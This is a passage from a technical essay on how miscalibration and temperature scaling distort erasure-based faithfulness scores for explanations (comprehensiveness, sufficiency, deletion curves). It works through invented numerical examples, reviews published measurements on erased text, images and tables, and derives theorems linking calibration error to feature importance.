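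Large logits can produce nearly the same scores without any repetition. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence from each word, and the rationale contributes 5 of a total lead of 12. Deleting the rationale leaves a lead of 7, so the comprehensiveness is 0.001. Keeping only the rationale leaves a lead of 5, so the probability drops by 0.007, which is a sufficiency of 0.993 on Carton and colleagues' scale. At $T = 3$, the two drops are 0.070 and 0.141. Judging by the raw scores, the rationale seems unnecessary, even though it supplied five twelfths of the evidence.

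Overconfidence can also make an explanation look better on both scores. If deleting the rationale takes the lead from 6 to −2 and keeping only the rationale takes it from 6 to 3, raw comprehensiveness is 0.878, compared with 0.542 after calibration, and raw sufficiency is 0.045, compared with 0.150. Overconfidence exaggerates the change in probability when the deletion crosses the decision boundary, but shrinks it when the rationale alone keeps the lead on the flat part of the curve.

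Underconfidence has the reverse effects. If the probabilities at $T = 3$ were the classifier's raw output and those at $T = 1$ were calibrated, the raw drop in probability would be too large for the fall from 6 to 2 and too small for the fall from 1 to −1. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs.

Neither score consistently rises or falls as confidence changes. The next table shows both scores for the explanation where the lead starts at 6 and drops to 2 without the rationale and to 3 with only the rationale.

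| Temperature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| 2.5 | 0.227 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.170 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.071 |

Both scores are small when the classifier is extremely confident, because the deletions hardly reduce its certainty, and when it is very unconfident, because the probability is close to 0.5 whatever the input contains. Mattei and Loureiro describe the limits that explain the two ends of the table. As the temperature rises, the probabilities approach an even split and every drop goes to 0. As the temperature falls towards 0, the top class's probability approaches 1, so the drop approaches 1 if the deletion changes the predicted class and 0 if it doesn't.

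If comprehensiveness and sufficiency both fall between two versions of a model, as they often did in a study that pruned layers from models, a change in confidence is a plausible cause. A better explanation should usually raise comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, and a worse one should do the opposite. But the joint fall is only a reason to check the model's confidence, because it doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell, and it could also happen if the model has come to rely on different words. Scores that move in opposite directions don't rule out a change in confidence either, as the deletion from 6 to −2 shows.

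### The ceiling on both scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each subtract a probability from the original confidence. That probability can't be less than 0, so neither score can exceed the original confidence. For an input with a lead of 1, the maximum score is 0.731 for the raw classifier and 0.583 for the calibrated one. If a classifier with many classes predicts a class with a confidence of 0.30, even a perfect rationale can't score above 0.30 on comprehensiveness.

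Comprehensiveness also has a lower limit, because the predicted class's probability can't exceed 1 after the words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues treat a negative score as a warning, since the classifier became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its prediction. At a lead of 6, the raw classifier's confidence is 0.998, so its comprehensiveness can't fall below −0.002. The calibrated confidence of 0.881 allows a score as low as −0.119. Overconfidence therefore keeps negative scores so close to zero that the warning is easy to miss on the inputs where the classifier is most certain.

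The practical limit is usually well below the ceiling, because a classifier that receives no words still gives each class some probability. Carton and colleagues, whose work comes closest to a published analysis of this problem, call the drop in predicted probability from the full input to the empty input the null difference. They use it as a baseline because they reason that no rationale should be much less sufficient than an empty one or much more comprehensive than the whole text. They say it depends on the balance of classes in the dataset, the model's learned bias terms, and the calibration of its probabilities.

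In their experiments, logistic regression often gave probabilities of only 0.5 to 0.7 on short film review snippets, so its null differences were small. When confidence has so little room to fall, almost any rationale gets good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. This helps explain why human rationales tended to score as more sufficient on the weaker classifiers. The same rationales had very low comprehensiveness on the older classifiers but scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on RoBERTa. A well-calibrated classifier can also have low confidence. If it is right 60% of the time, its confidence should be about 0.60, and its scores will still fall within a narrow range.

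Carton and colleagues divide comprehensiveness by the null difference to put models on the same scale. This adjusts for the range but not for the shape of the probability curve within it. If the classifier gives 0.5 to an empty input, the null difference for an input with a lead of 6 is 0.498 for the raw classifier and 0.381 for the calibrated one. The normalised comprehensiveness of the deletion from 6 to 2 is 0.235 for the raw classifier and 0.578 for the calibrated one. Normalisation therefore raises the ratio of the calibrated score to the raw one from 1.9 to 2.5. Dividing by a small null difference can also inflate scores. Carton and colleagues found that the logistic regression, which looked underconfident, had very high normalised values on both measures, which they attribute to its small null differences.

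The same problem affects deletion curves. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) compare image classifiers before and after calibration. They divide each deletion curve by its starting probability because the uncalibrated models start higher. In the two-class example, a deletion from 6 to 2 leaves 88% of the starting probability for the raw classifier and 75% for the calibrated one, so the normalised curves still differ. Scafarto and colleagues report that removing image regions in random order gave similar normalised curves before and after calibration. They take this as evidence that the normalisation adds no bias in their models, but the formula doesn't guarantee the same for other models.

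Normalised scores are also used to compare differently trained models. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training*, train text classifiers to resist small changes to the input and to attend to the words that an attribution method ranks highest. They normalise sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher is better for both. On film review snippets, the training raised the sufficiency of one attention-based method from 0.51 to 0.68 and its comprehensiveness from 0.39 to 0.56. For random rationales, sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and comprehensiveness rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Random rationales can't have become more or less faithful, so the training must have changed how the model responds to missing words in general. The scores can't show whether a change in confidence contributed.

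In one experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* computes both scores from the logarithm of the probability. This removes the ceiling, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, but it doesn't prevent saturation near 1. The fall from 6 to 2 scores 0.124 for the raw classifier and 0.287 for the calibrated one. The curve doesn't affect drops in log-odds, since changing the temperature divides them all by the same number.

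### When the ranking of explanations changes

Temperature scaling can't reorder explanations of a single two-class input at one rationale size, but averaging over several sizes can change the order.

Suppose two methods each provide a short and a long rationale for an input with a lead of 6. Deleting the first method's short rationale has no effect, but deleting its long one lowers the lead to −1. Deleting the second method's short rationale lowers the lead to 2, and deleting its long one lowers it to 1. Averaged over both sizes, raw comprehensiveness is 0.364 for the first method and 0.192 for the second. With calibrated probabilities, the averages are 0.232 and 0.259, so the second method scores higher. The raw score overweights crossing the decision boundary and underweights the second method's steady progress towards it because the classifier is overconfident.

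The order of the methods can also change in scores averaged over inputs, even with a single rationale size. In the next example, also invented, method A finds important words only in an input where the classifier is confident, and method B only in an input where it is unsure.

| Method | Confident input | Unsure input | Average raw drop | Average calibrated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 2 | stays at 1 | 0.058 | 0.110 |
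| B | stays at 6 | 1 to 0 | 0.116 | 0.041 |

Method B scores twice as high as method A on the raw classifier, but method A scores more than twice as high as method B after calibration. The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 1.36, so the reversal doesn't require extreme overconfidence. It happens because a small change in the raw classifier's lead affects the probability about 80 times as much at a lead of 1 as at a lead of 6, compared with only 2.3 times as much at $T = 3$. The average score on a strongly overconfident classifier therefore depends mostly on the inputs it is least sure about, unless a deletion moves a confident input close to the boundary or past it.

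With three or more classes, the ranking can change even on one input with one rationale size. Let $g_k$ be the lead of the predicted class over each other class $k$. The predicted class then has the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{-g_k/T}}$$

so its probability depends on every rival, not just the closest one. Suppose that deleting one method's rationale leaves leads of 1 and 10 over the two rivals, while deleting another's leaves leads of 1.8 and 1.8. At $T = 1$, the remaining probabilities are 0.731 and 0.752, so the first method has the higher comprehensiveness. At $T = 3$, they are 0.571 and 0.477, and the second method wins. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.15.

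*Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) describes how temperature scaling can change the same probability to different values, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In the example, the deletion that leaves leads of 1 and 10 gives nearly all the remaining probability to one rival. The other deletion divides it equally between two rivals, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. This dependence on other classes is also why *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) computes deletion curves from the predicted class's logit instead of its probability.

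Published examples of such reversals come from research on confidence, not on explanations. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. In its three-class example, one input has higher confidence than another at $T = 1$ (0.576 and 0.512) but lower confidence at $T = 3$ (0.411 and 0.428). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the order of three images by confidence is different at each of three temperatures, 0.3, 1 and 3. These examples apply directly to erasure tests, since a classifier processes two shortened versions of a review as separate inputs.

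It is less clear how often reversals happen in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that temperature can help to reorder only a "vanishingly small" set of inputs, those whose other logits satisfy an exact equality at the fitted temperature. This seems too pessimistic, because the equality describes a tie, and two inputs can change places if they tie at any temperature between $T = 1$ and the fitted one. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) offers some evidence that the reordering matters on real data. It constructs sets of labels meant to include the correct one, and calibrated models produced smaller sets. The paper attributes this to a better order of probabilities across inputs, since calibration can't change the order of labels within one input.

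Evidence also suggests that rankings of explanation methods are fairly stable. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares methods on three datasets and finds that their performance stays consistent whether it measures the fractional change in logits or in probabilities. Edin and colleagues rescale each input's score by the lowest and highest scores that any ranking of its words could obtain, which changes how much each input counts in the average. They use Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, to compare the rankings of methods and models before and after rescaling. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for explanation methods, across five datasets and both scores, and from 0.25 to 1.0 for models. They warn that they did not test enough models and tasks to be sure that rankings of methods within a model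 are always reliable.

Neither study varied the temperature, so they provide only indirect evidence about miscalibration. They suggest that a large difference between two methods on the same model will usually remain when calibration changes, while a small one may not. Differences between models are much less reliable.

These examples keep the rationales fixed while the temperature changes. If an analyst calibrates the model and then reruns the explanation method, the rationales may change too. With two classes, a simple gradient ranking stays the same, because a new temperature multiplies every feature's gradient by the same positive number. The ranking can change with methods that average over many altered inputs, because the multiplier differs from one altered input to the next. Scafarto and colleagues found that calibration changed the heat maps of image classifiers, especially those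 from methods that use only the model's output probabilities.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that rankings can depend heavily on the quantity a method explains. It ranks the words or word fragments in a prompt by their importance to the next one generated, using the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability. The rank correlations between the three versions were only 0.47 to 0.62, and the five most important items overlapped by 43% to 60%. Changing the temperature is a smaller change than switching quantities, but if it shifted the rankings similarly, the rationales themselves would change. A comparison of scores before and after calibration therefore mixes the effect of different rationales with the effect of different probabilities, unless the analyst also scores the original rationales on the calibrated model.

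## Calibration on inputs with parts removed

The worked examples of overconfidence assumed that one temperature calibrates a classifier both on full inputs and on inputs with words removed. People usually fit and check calibration only on ordinary inputs, but an erasure test also uses the probability for an input that nobody would have written. Without "superb" and "smiling", the film review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is and I left". The training data contains few sentences like this, so training did little to make the classifier's probability for it accurate.

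If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on full inputs, all the calibration error in its comprehensiveness comes from the erased input. Calibrating it on full inputs alone can make the score less accurate. The sentiment classifier gave 0.92 on the full input and 0.35 on the erased input. Both were 0.12 too high, so the errors cancelled and the comprehensiveness of 0.57 was right. Temperature scaling on full reviews corrects the 0.92 to 0.80 with $T$ ≈ 1.76, but the same $T$ raises the 0.35 to 0.41, further from the true frequency of 0.23. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.39, although the true frequencies still differ by 0.57.

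### What calibration under erasure means

To measure calibration under erasure, one removes features from labelled inputs and lets each erased input keep the label of the original. Let $x$ be an input with true class $Y$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the same input after erasure. The classifier is calibrated under erasure if

$$P(Y = k \mid m(\tilde{x})_k = p) = p \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

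This is class-wise calibration, the version that erasure scores need, applied to erased inputs.

Whether a classifier is calibrated on inputs with parts removed depends on how the features are removed (deleting words and masking them are different tests), how much is removed, and how the features are chosen. A classifier may be calibrated on images with a random tenth blurred but badly miscalibrated on images with half blacked out.

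A review that has lost nearly all its words can sensibly keep the label "positive" if the probability is a guess about the original review, based on the words that remain. This works even when no words remain, since a calibrated classifier would then return each class's share of the data. Decker and colleagues treat these shares as the ideal output for a fully erased input.

A shortened text can look like a complete one. Suppose deletion reduces 100 reviews to the single word "good", and 15 of them are negative reviews that originally said "not good", while the other 85 are positive. The calibrated probability of a positive review under erasure is then 0.85. But if 95% of people who write the one-word review "good" liked the film, the correct probability for a complete review is 0.95. The classifier has to give both inputs the same probability because they are the same string, so it can't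 be calibrated for both groups. Some miscalibration under erasure therefore arises because the test differs from the classifier's normal task, not because the classifier handles normal text badly. Replacing words with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word, avoids the ambiguity, but only if the classifier has learned in training to treat the symbol as a missing word.

Having people relabel the fragments would show what a reader can conclude from them. An analyst who wants to interpret comprehensiveness as a drop in the chance that the original prediction is correct needs the original labels instead.

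### Earlier findings on erased text and images

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), an early study of confidence on erased text, repeatedly removes the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stays the same. It covers SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph; SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another; and a set of questions about images. It removes words only from the question or, in SNLI, from the second sentence. A search over several removal orders left an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on the image questions.

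The models stayed confident on shortened inputs. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the image questions. People did much worse on the shortened inputs. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on the image questions. On SNLI, it fell from 76.4 to 27.7 for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but only from 55.4 to 52.7 for neutral pairs.

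These models were not necessarily miscalibrated under erasure as defined above, although Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. The procedure never lets the prediction change, so accuracy against the original labels is exactly the same on the shortened inputs as on the full ones. Average confidence barely changed, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same. The models were overconfident compared with what a person could justify from the remaining words.

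Some of that confidence may have had a statistical basis. Feng and colleagues note that the second sentences in SNLI contain patterns that let a model predict the label without the first sentence. They also gave 50 shortened SNLI inputs from each class to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This agreement is probably too high to come from a quirk of one network.

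They suggest that a model should be as uncertain as possible on such fragments, because the fragments don't belong to any class. This conflicts with calibration under erasure when the classes are not equally common. If 60% of reviews are positive, a model that predicts a 50% chance of "positive" on an uninformative fragment is off by 10 percentage points.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why the output on an erased input can be close to arbitrary. Its hypothetical example is BERT, a language model, trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Erasing the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Nothing in that training moves the model's output for the mask token towards the base rate. The output depends largely on the random starting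 weights and the training settings, yet comprehensiveness subtracts it from the original probability for every word.

Hase and colleagues also tested how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film review snippets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words or word fragments at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the missing words with mask tokens or made the network's attention mechanism skip them. On the film reviews, replacing each missing word's numerical representation with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did. Cutting the words out of the text, as DeYoung and colleagues do, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than skipping them. The effect of removing the same words therefore depended on the method, though this doesn't establish miscalibration,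 since confidence may have fallen as much as accuracy.

Parts of an image are harder to remove than parts of a text because most networks need a value for every pixel. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a quarter of the image missing, the network's new predictions had little to do with the original class. With half missing, its predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the black squares resembled those objects. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out entirely, mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related classes.

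Missingness bias also kept a faithfulness test from distinguishing LIME explanations from random ones for ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed about equally often whether the ranking came from LIME on the same network, LIME on a different network, or random choice. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness, although it measures changes in probability rather than changes of class. If black squares move probability from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle" wherever they are placed, any rationale appears important.

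### Calibration errors measured on tables and images

None of these three studies reports calibration error on erased inputs. Decker and colleagues measured it using the original labels. On four tabular datasets, they tested a standard feed-forward network (MLP) and a ResNet adapted to tables, erasing a feature by replacing it with its mean. On ImageNet photographs with parts set to zero or blurred, they tested ResNet50, DenseNet121, a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, which matches images to class descriptions without training on the specific task. They estimated each error on at least 5,000 inputs not used for calibration.

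Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For inputs that receive the same list of class probabilities $q$, let $\pi_k$ be the actual frequency of class $k$. Their contribution to the error is

$$\sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

and the calibration error is the average over all inputs. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and has no upper limit. If a two-class model always gives its prediction a probability of 0.58 but is right only half the time, the error is 0.013. If it gives 0.95 and is right half the time, the error is 0.83. These values are not on the same scale as ECE.

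The next table shows the largest error at any erasure level on tabular data, before and after ordinary temperature scaling with a single $T$ fitted on intact inputs.

| Dataset | MLP before | MLP after | ResNet before | ResNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Covertype | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.096 | 0.141 |
| Credit | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| Pol | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.863 | 1.017 |

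The corresponding errors on images were:

| Model | Zeros before | Zeros after | Blur before | Blur after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.416 | 0.166 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.055 | 0.025 |

Before calibration, the largest errors ranged from 0.012 to 0.863 on tabular data and from 0.037 to 0.418 on images. Temperature scaling increased the largest error in nine of the sixteen cases: seven of the eight tabular cases and both ViT cases. It reduced the largest error for the other image models, but ResNet50 still had errors of 0.166 and 0.181.

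Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on erased inputs if a model is underconfident on intact inputs and overconfident on erased ones. Suppose a two-class model gives many intact inputs a confidence of 0.88 and is right on 95% of them. The fitted temperature is about 0.68, which raises the 0.88 to 0.95. If the model also gives 0.88 to some erased inputs but is right on only 60% of them, the same temperature raises that confidence to 0.95 too, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 28 percentage points to 35. The divergence doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the published errors don't show whether this happened to ViT. Scaling would also worsen calibration on erased inputs if the model were overconfident on intact inputs and underconfident on erased ones.

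Erasing parts of the image with zeros instead of blur made ViT's largest error seven times as high and DenseNet121's five times as high, but barely changed ResNet50's. A blurred region still shows rough colours and shapes, so it may be closer to the training images, but this doesn't explain why ResNet50 gained nothing from blur. A calibration result for one erasing method therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even with the same model and photographs.

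Calibration error also tended to rise as more of the input was erased. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, found this tendency in DenseNet, ViT and SigLIP when pixels were set to zero, but ResNet50 had its worst errors at low erasure levels. The later study found the same tendency in both types of network across ten tabular datasets.

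The deletion area and AOPC combine several erasure levels, so the calibration error changes along a single curve. If the error grows with erasure, the later points are the least reliable. For a model like ResNet50, the early points are the least reliable, and those are the points where a faithful ranking should make the curve fall. An average error over all levels can hide this variation. With zeros, ViT's error averaged 0.094 but reached 0.262.

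Decker and colleagues show that calibration on intact inputs doesn't carry over to erased ones, but their numbers are not typical of current classifiers. All the photographs came from one dataset, and the models didn't include the newer, underconfident designs that Hekler and colleagues tested. A calibration error of 0.3 also doesn't mean that comprehensiveness is off by 0.3, because the error is measured as a divergence across all classes, while comprehensiveness uses only one. Decker and colleagues' theorems relate calibration error to feature importance, not to erasure scores.

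### Text classifiers and language models

There seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of calibration error on erased text, either for text classifiers or language models used as classifiers. Decker and colleagues listed natural language as future work in their workshop paper, but added tabular data instead in their later study. This gap is significant because the standard forms of comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text.

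Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with up to 90% of the words replaced at random by "UNKWORDS". They compared how often the model chose each answer on these questions and on the originals. In their experience across text, images and tables, the shift in how often a model gives each answer depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

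Such a shift in predicted classes is different from a calibration error and can occur without one. Sridhar and colleagues distinguish their work from Decker and colleagues' on this point. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and a classifier predicts "positive" for exactly 60% of full reviews. If it is perfectly calibrated on blank reviews, it returns a probability of 0.60 for each one, so it predicts "positive" for all of them. The share of positive predictions rises from 60% to 100%, a divergence of 0.51 on Sridhar and colleagues' measure, while the calibration error is zero.

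The measure can also miss serious miscalibration. If a classifier keeps predicting each class equally often but its confidence is far too high, the divergence is zero. Temperature scaling can correct or worsen the confidence without affecting the measure, because it never changes the predicted class. The results for Llama therefore show that missing words can change which answers a language model chooses, but they do not show whether its probabilities are accurate.

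A language model's ability to process varied text does not guarantee that it is well calibrated on text with parts erased. Dhar and colleagues often found large calibration errors on intact text, and there is no obvious reason why gaps or filler words would reduce those errors.

### Random removal and removal by importance

Even a good measurement of calibration under erasure may cover the wrong inputs if it removes features at random. Decker and colleagues choose random sets of features at each erasure level when they fit their recalibration method. This suits explanation methods like LIME, which query the model on many random deletions. But a comprehensiveness test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, and a sufficiency test removes all the others.

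Suppose 1,000 reviews each contain two words that matter. In 400 reviews both words are praise, and all 400 are positive. In another 400 both are complaints, and all 400 are negative. The remaining 200 have one of each, and 150 of them are positive. A classifier calibrated on full reviews gives the three groups probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.75 for "positive". If someone removes one of the two words at random from each review, praise remains in 500 reviews, of which 475 are positive, and a complaint remains in the other 500, of which 75 are positive. If the classifier gives these fragments probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, it is perfectly calibrated under random removal.

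Now suppose a faithful explanation identifies the word that most supports the predicted class. The classifier predicts "positive" for mixed reviews, so in a mixed review that word is always the praise. The table shows the actual share of positive reviews when the praise is removed, which leaves the complaint, and when only the praise is kept.

| Word left | Classifier's probability | Random removal | Top word removed | Only top word kept |
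|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Complaint | 0.15 | 15% | 25% | 0% |

Both scores use the same classifier and the same two fragments, but the reviews that produce each fragment differ between the scores. The classifier's probability of "positive" is too low for both fragments when they are made by removing the explanation's top word, and too high for both when they are made by keeping only that word. A single correction to the classifier's output for each fragment would therefore not calibrate it for both scores.

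Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain on shortened inputs. When they shortened those inputs by repeatedly removing the least important word, the average number of words left on SQuAD after another round of shortening rose from 2.3 to 5.0, so the model needed more of the question to keep its prediction. Fine-tuning on inputs cut at random to the same lengths brought no such improvement. The experiment changed the model's training, not just its temperature, and didn't measure calibration, but it suggests that success on randomly erased inputs is weak evidence of success on inputs with words removed selectively.

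Selection is an even bigger problem when a method searches for the rationale with the best score. Suppose ten different deletions should all leave a probability of 0.50, but calibration errors spread the classifier's outputs evenly between 0.40 and 0.60. The average is correct, but a search for the highest comprehensiveness picks the deletion that leaves 0.40. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best search method tested by Hase and colleagues had a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for LIME. The same search scored 47.8 on models also trained on randomly erased inputs. They argue that when erased inputs are unlike the training data, a search can more easily get high scores by finding deletions that push confidence to 0 or 1.

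Random and selective removal sometimes have similar effects. For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues found that predictions shifted towards unrelated classes whether they removed patches at random, from most to least important, or from least to most important. On this network, their faithfulness test also gave LIME and a random ranking similar scores. On the vision transformer, removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed more predictions than removing random ones. Random removal may therefore be a poor substitute for selective removal on the models where erasure tests can be used to distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

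## What can be proved about calibration error and feature importance

Decker and colleagues state two theorems that relate calibration error on erased inputs to feature importance. One covers how much a set of features improves a model's predictions across a dataset, and the other covers the attribution values for a single input. Applying either theorem to comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires a further step.

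### Predictive power in three parts

Let $m_S(x)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ stay in the input and the rest are erased, and let $m_\emptyset(x)$ be its output when everything is erased. Decker and colleagues take their measure of importance from 2020 work by Covert, Lundberg and Lee. The predictive power of $S$ is the amount by which seeing those features lowers the model's average cross-entropy loss:

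$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln m_\emptyset(X)_Y\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln m_S(X)_Y\right]$$

Here $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its true class. Theorem 3.2 splits this quantity into three parts:

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D(P_Y \,\|\, m_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(m_S; Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\text{CE}(m_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The baseline bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual class frequencies $P_Y$ and the model's output on a fully erased input. It is zero when the two match. The information term is the mutual information between the model's output and the true class, which is how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. The calibration error is the same divergence-based measure that Decker and colleagues used on tables and photographs. All three are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

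The identity takes only a few lines to derive. For all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities $q$, with $\pi_k$ again the actual frequency of class $k$ among them, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k + \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the classes in this group, the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. The second sum is the group's contribution to the calibration error. Averaging over all groups gives a loss of $H(Y \mid m_S) + \text{CE}(m_S)$. When everything is erased, the model returns the same output for every input, so there is only one group and the loss is $H(Y) + D(P_Y \,\|\, m_\emptyset)$. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives the theorem, because $H(Y) - H(Y \mid m_S)$ is the mutual information.

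The last part of the derivation assumes that a fully erased input contains no information for the model. This holds if erasure replaces every feature with zero or its mean. It can fail for blur, which Decker and colleagues also use, because a completely blurred photograph still shows some colour. One then has to subtract the information in the blurred image, and the baseline bias becomes the calibration error on blurred images.

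### A model that is right 80% of the time and claims 99%

Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model that sees the features in $S$ predicts the right class 80% of the time but always with a confidence of 0.99. With everything erased, it returns 0.50 for each class, so the baseline bias is zero. The other two terms are

$$I = \ln 2 + 0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.193$$

$$\text{CE} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.99} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01} = 0.429$$

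The predictive power is therefore 0.193 − 0.429 = −0.236, which means that the features increase the model's loss. Its average loss is 0.929 with the features and 0.693 without them, because log loss is very high for the one prediction in five that is wrong at 99% confidence. Someone who uses these probabilities as they are would get a lower loss by ignoring the features and predicting 50% every time.

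Dividing the logits by about 3.31 lowers the confidence to 0.80, which removes the calibration error and raises the predictive power to 0.193. The information term stays the same because temperature scaling maps distinct outputs to distinct outputs, so no information about the class is lost.

Miscalibration can also change which features look most important. Suppose the model is only 70% accurate with another set of features, but its confidence is exactly 70%. These features have a predictive power of 0.082, which ranks them above the first set on the raw model, even though the first set gives the model more than twice as much information. The baseline bias does not affect this ranking because it is the same for every set of features on a given model. If the calibration errors were also the same, the ranking would depend only on the information.

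How much a given error matters depends on the task. An output can carry at most 0.693 nats about two equally common classes, so an error of 0.4 is more than half the maximum. With 1,000 equally common classes the maximum is 6.9 nats, and the largest error that Decker and colleagues measured on photographs, 0.418, is about 6% of it. That error may still be large compared with the information left in a mostly erased photograph.

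### What a perfectly calibrated model would give

It follows directly that if the model is perfectly calibrated under every erasure, including full erasure, then $v(S) = I(m_S; Y)$ (Corollary 3.3). Decker and colleagues call this mutual information an idealised predictive power that only a perfectly calibrated model can attain, and conclude that calibration error "directly undermines" predictive power.

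The third term lowers measured importance, but miscalibration on the fully erased input raises it. If the overconfident model returned 0.90 for one class when everything was erased, the baseline bias would be 0.511 and the predictive power would be 0.511 + 0.193 − 0.429 = 0.275. That is higher than the calibrated value of 0.193, even though the model has become worse, because a bad guess without the features makes the features look more useful. Calibration error can therefore raise or lower measured importance, and high predictive power does not indicate good calibration.

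The corollary also concerns only the information about the class in the model's output, which may be less than the features contain. Calibration lets us interpret $I(m_S; Y)$ as information about the world, but a highly informative feature adds nothing to it if the model ignores that feature.

Decker and colleagues add that the ideal classifier, which returns the true class probabilities for every intact input, is also calibrated under erasure. This holds if erasure averages the classifier's output over the values the missing features could plausibly take, given the remaining ones. It fails for simpler replacements. Suppose the class is "yes" exactly when a certain feature is 1, which happens half the time. If erasure sets that feature to 0, the ideal classifier predicts "no" with certainty and is wrong on half of the erased inputs.

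### The bound for a single explanation

Theorem 3.4 concerns explanations of individual predictions. It covers methods, such as Shapley values and LIME, that compute each attribution as a weighted sum of the model's outputs on different subsets of the features, with bounded weights.

The film review shows how calibration error enters such a sum. The two features are "superb" and "smiling", and the other words stay in place. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 with both words, 0.80 with only "superb", 0.74 with only "smiling" and 0.35 with neither. The Shapley value of "superb" is the average effect of adding it to the review with neither word (0.45) and to the review with "smiling" (0.18), which is 0.315. The value of "smiling" is 0.255. If calibration lowers the 0.92 to 0.80 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged, both values fall by 0.06, so the mean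 squared difference between the two explanations is 0.0036.

The theorem is meant to limit this difference. Let $\phi_i$ be the attribution of feature $i$ out of $d$ features, $\phi_i^*$ the attribution that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would give, and $\text{CE}_{\max}$ the largest calibration error over all subsets of features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\phi_i - \phi_i^*\right)^2 \le 2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

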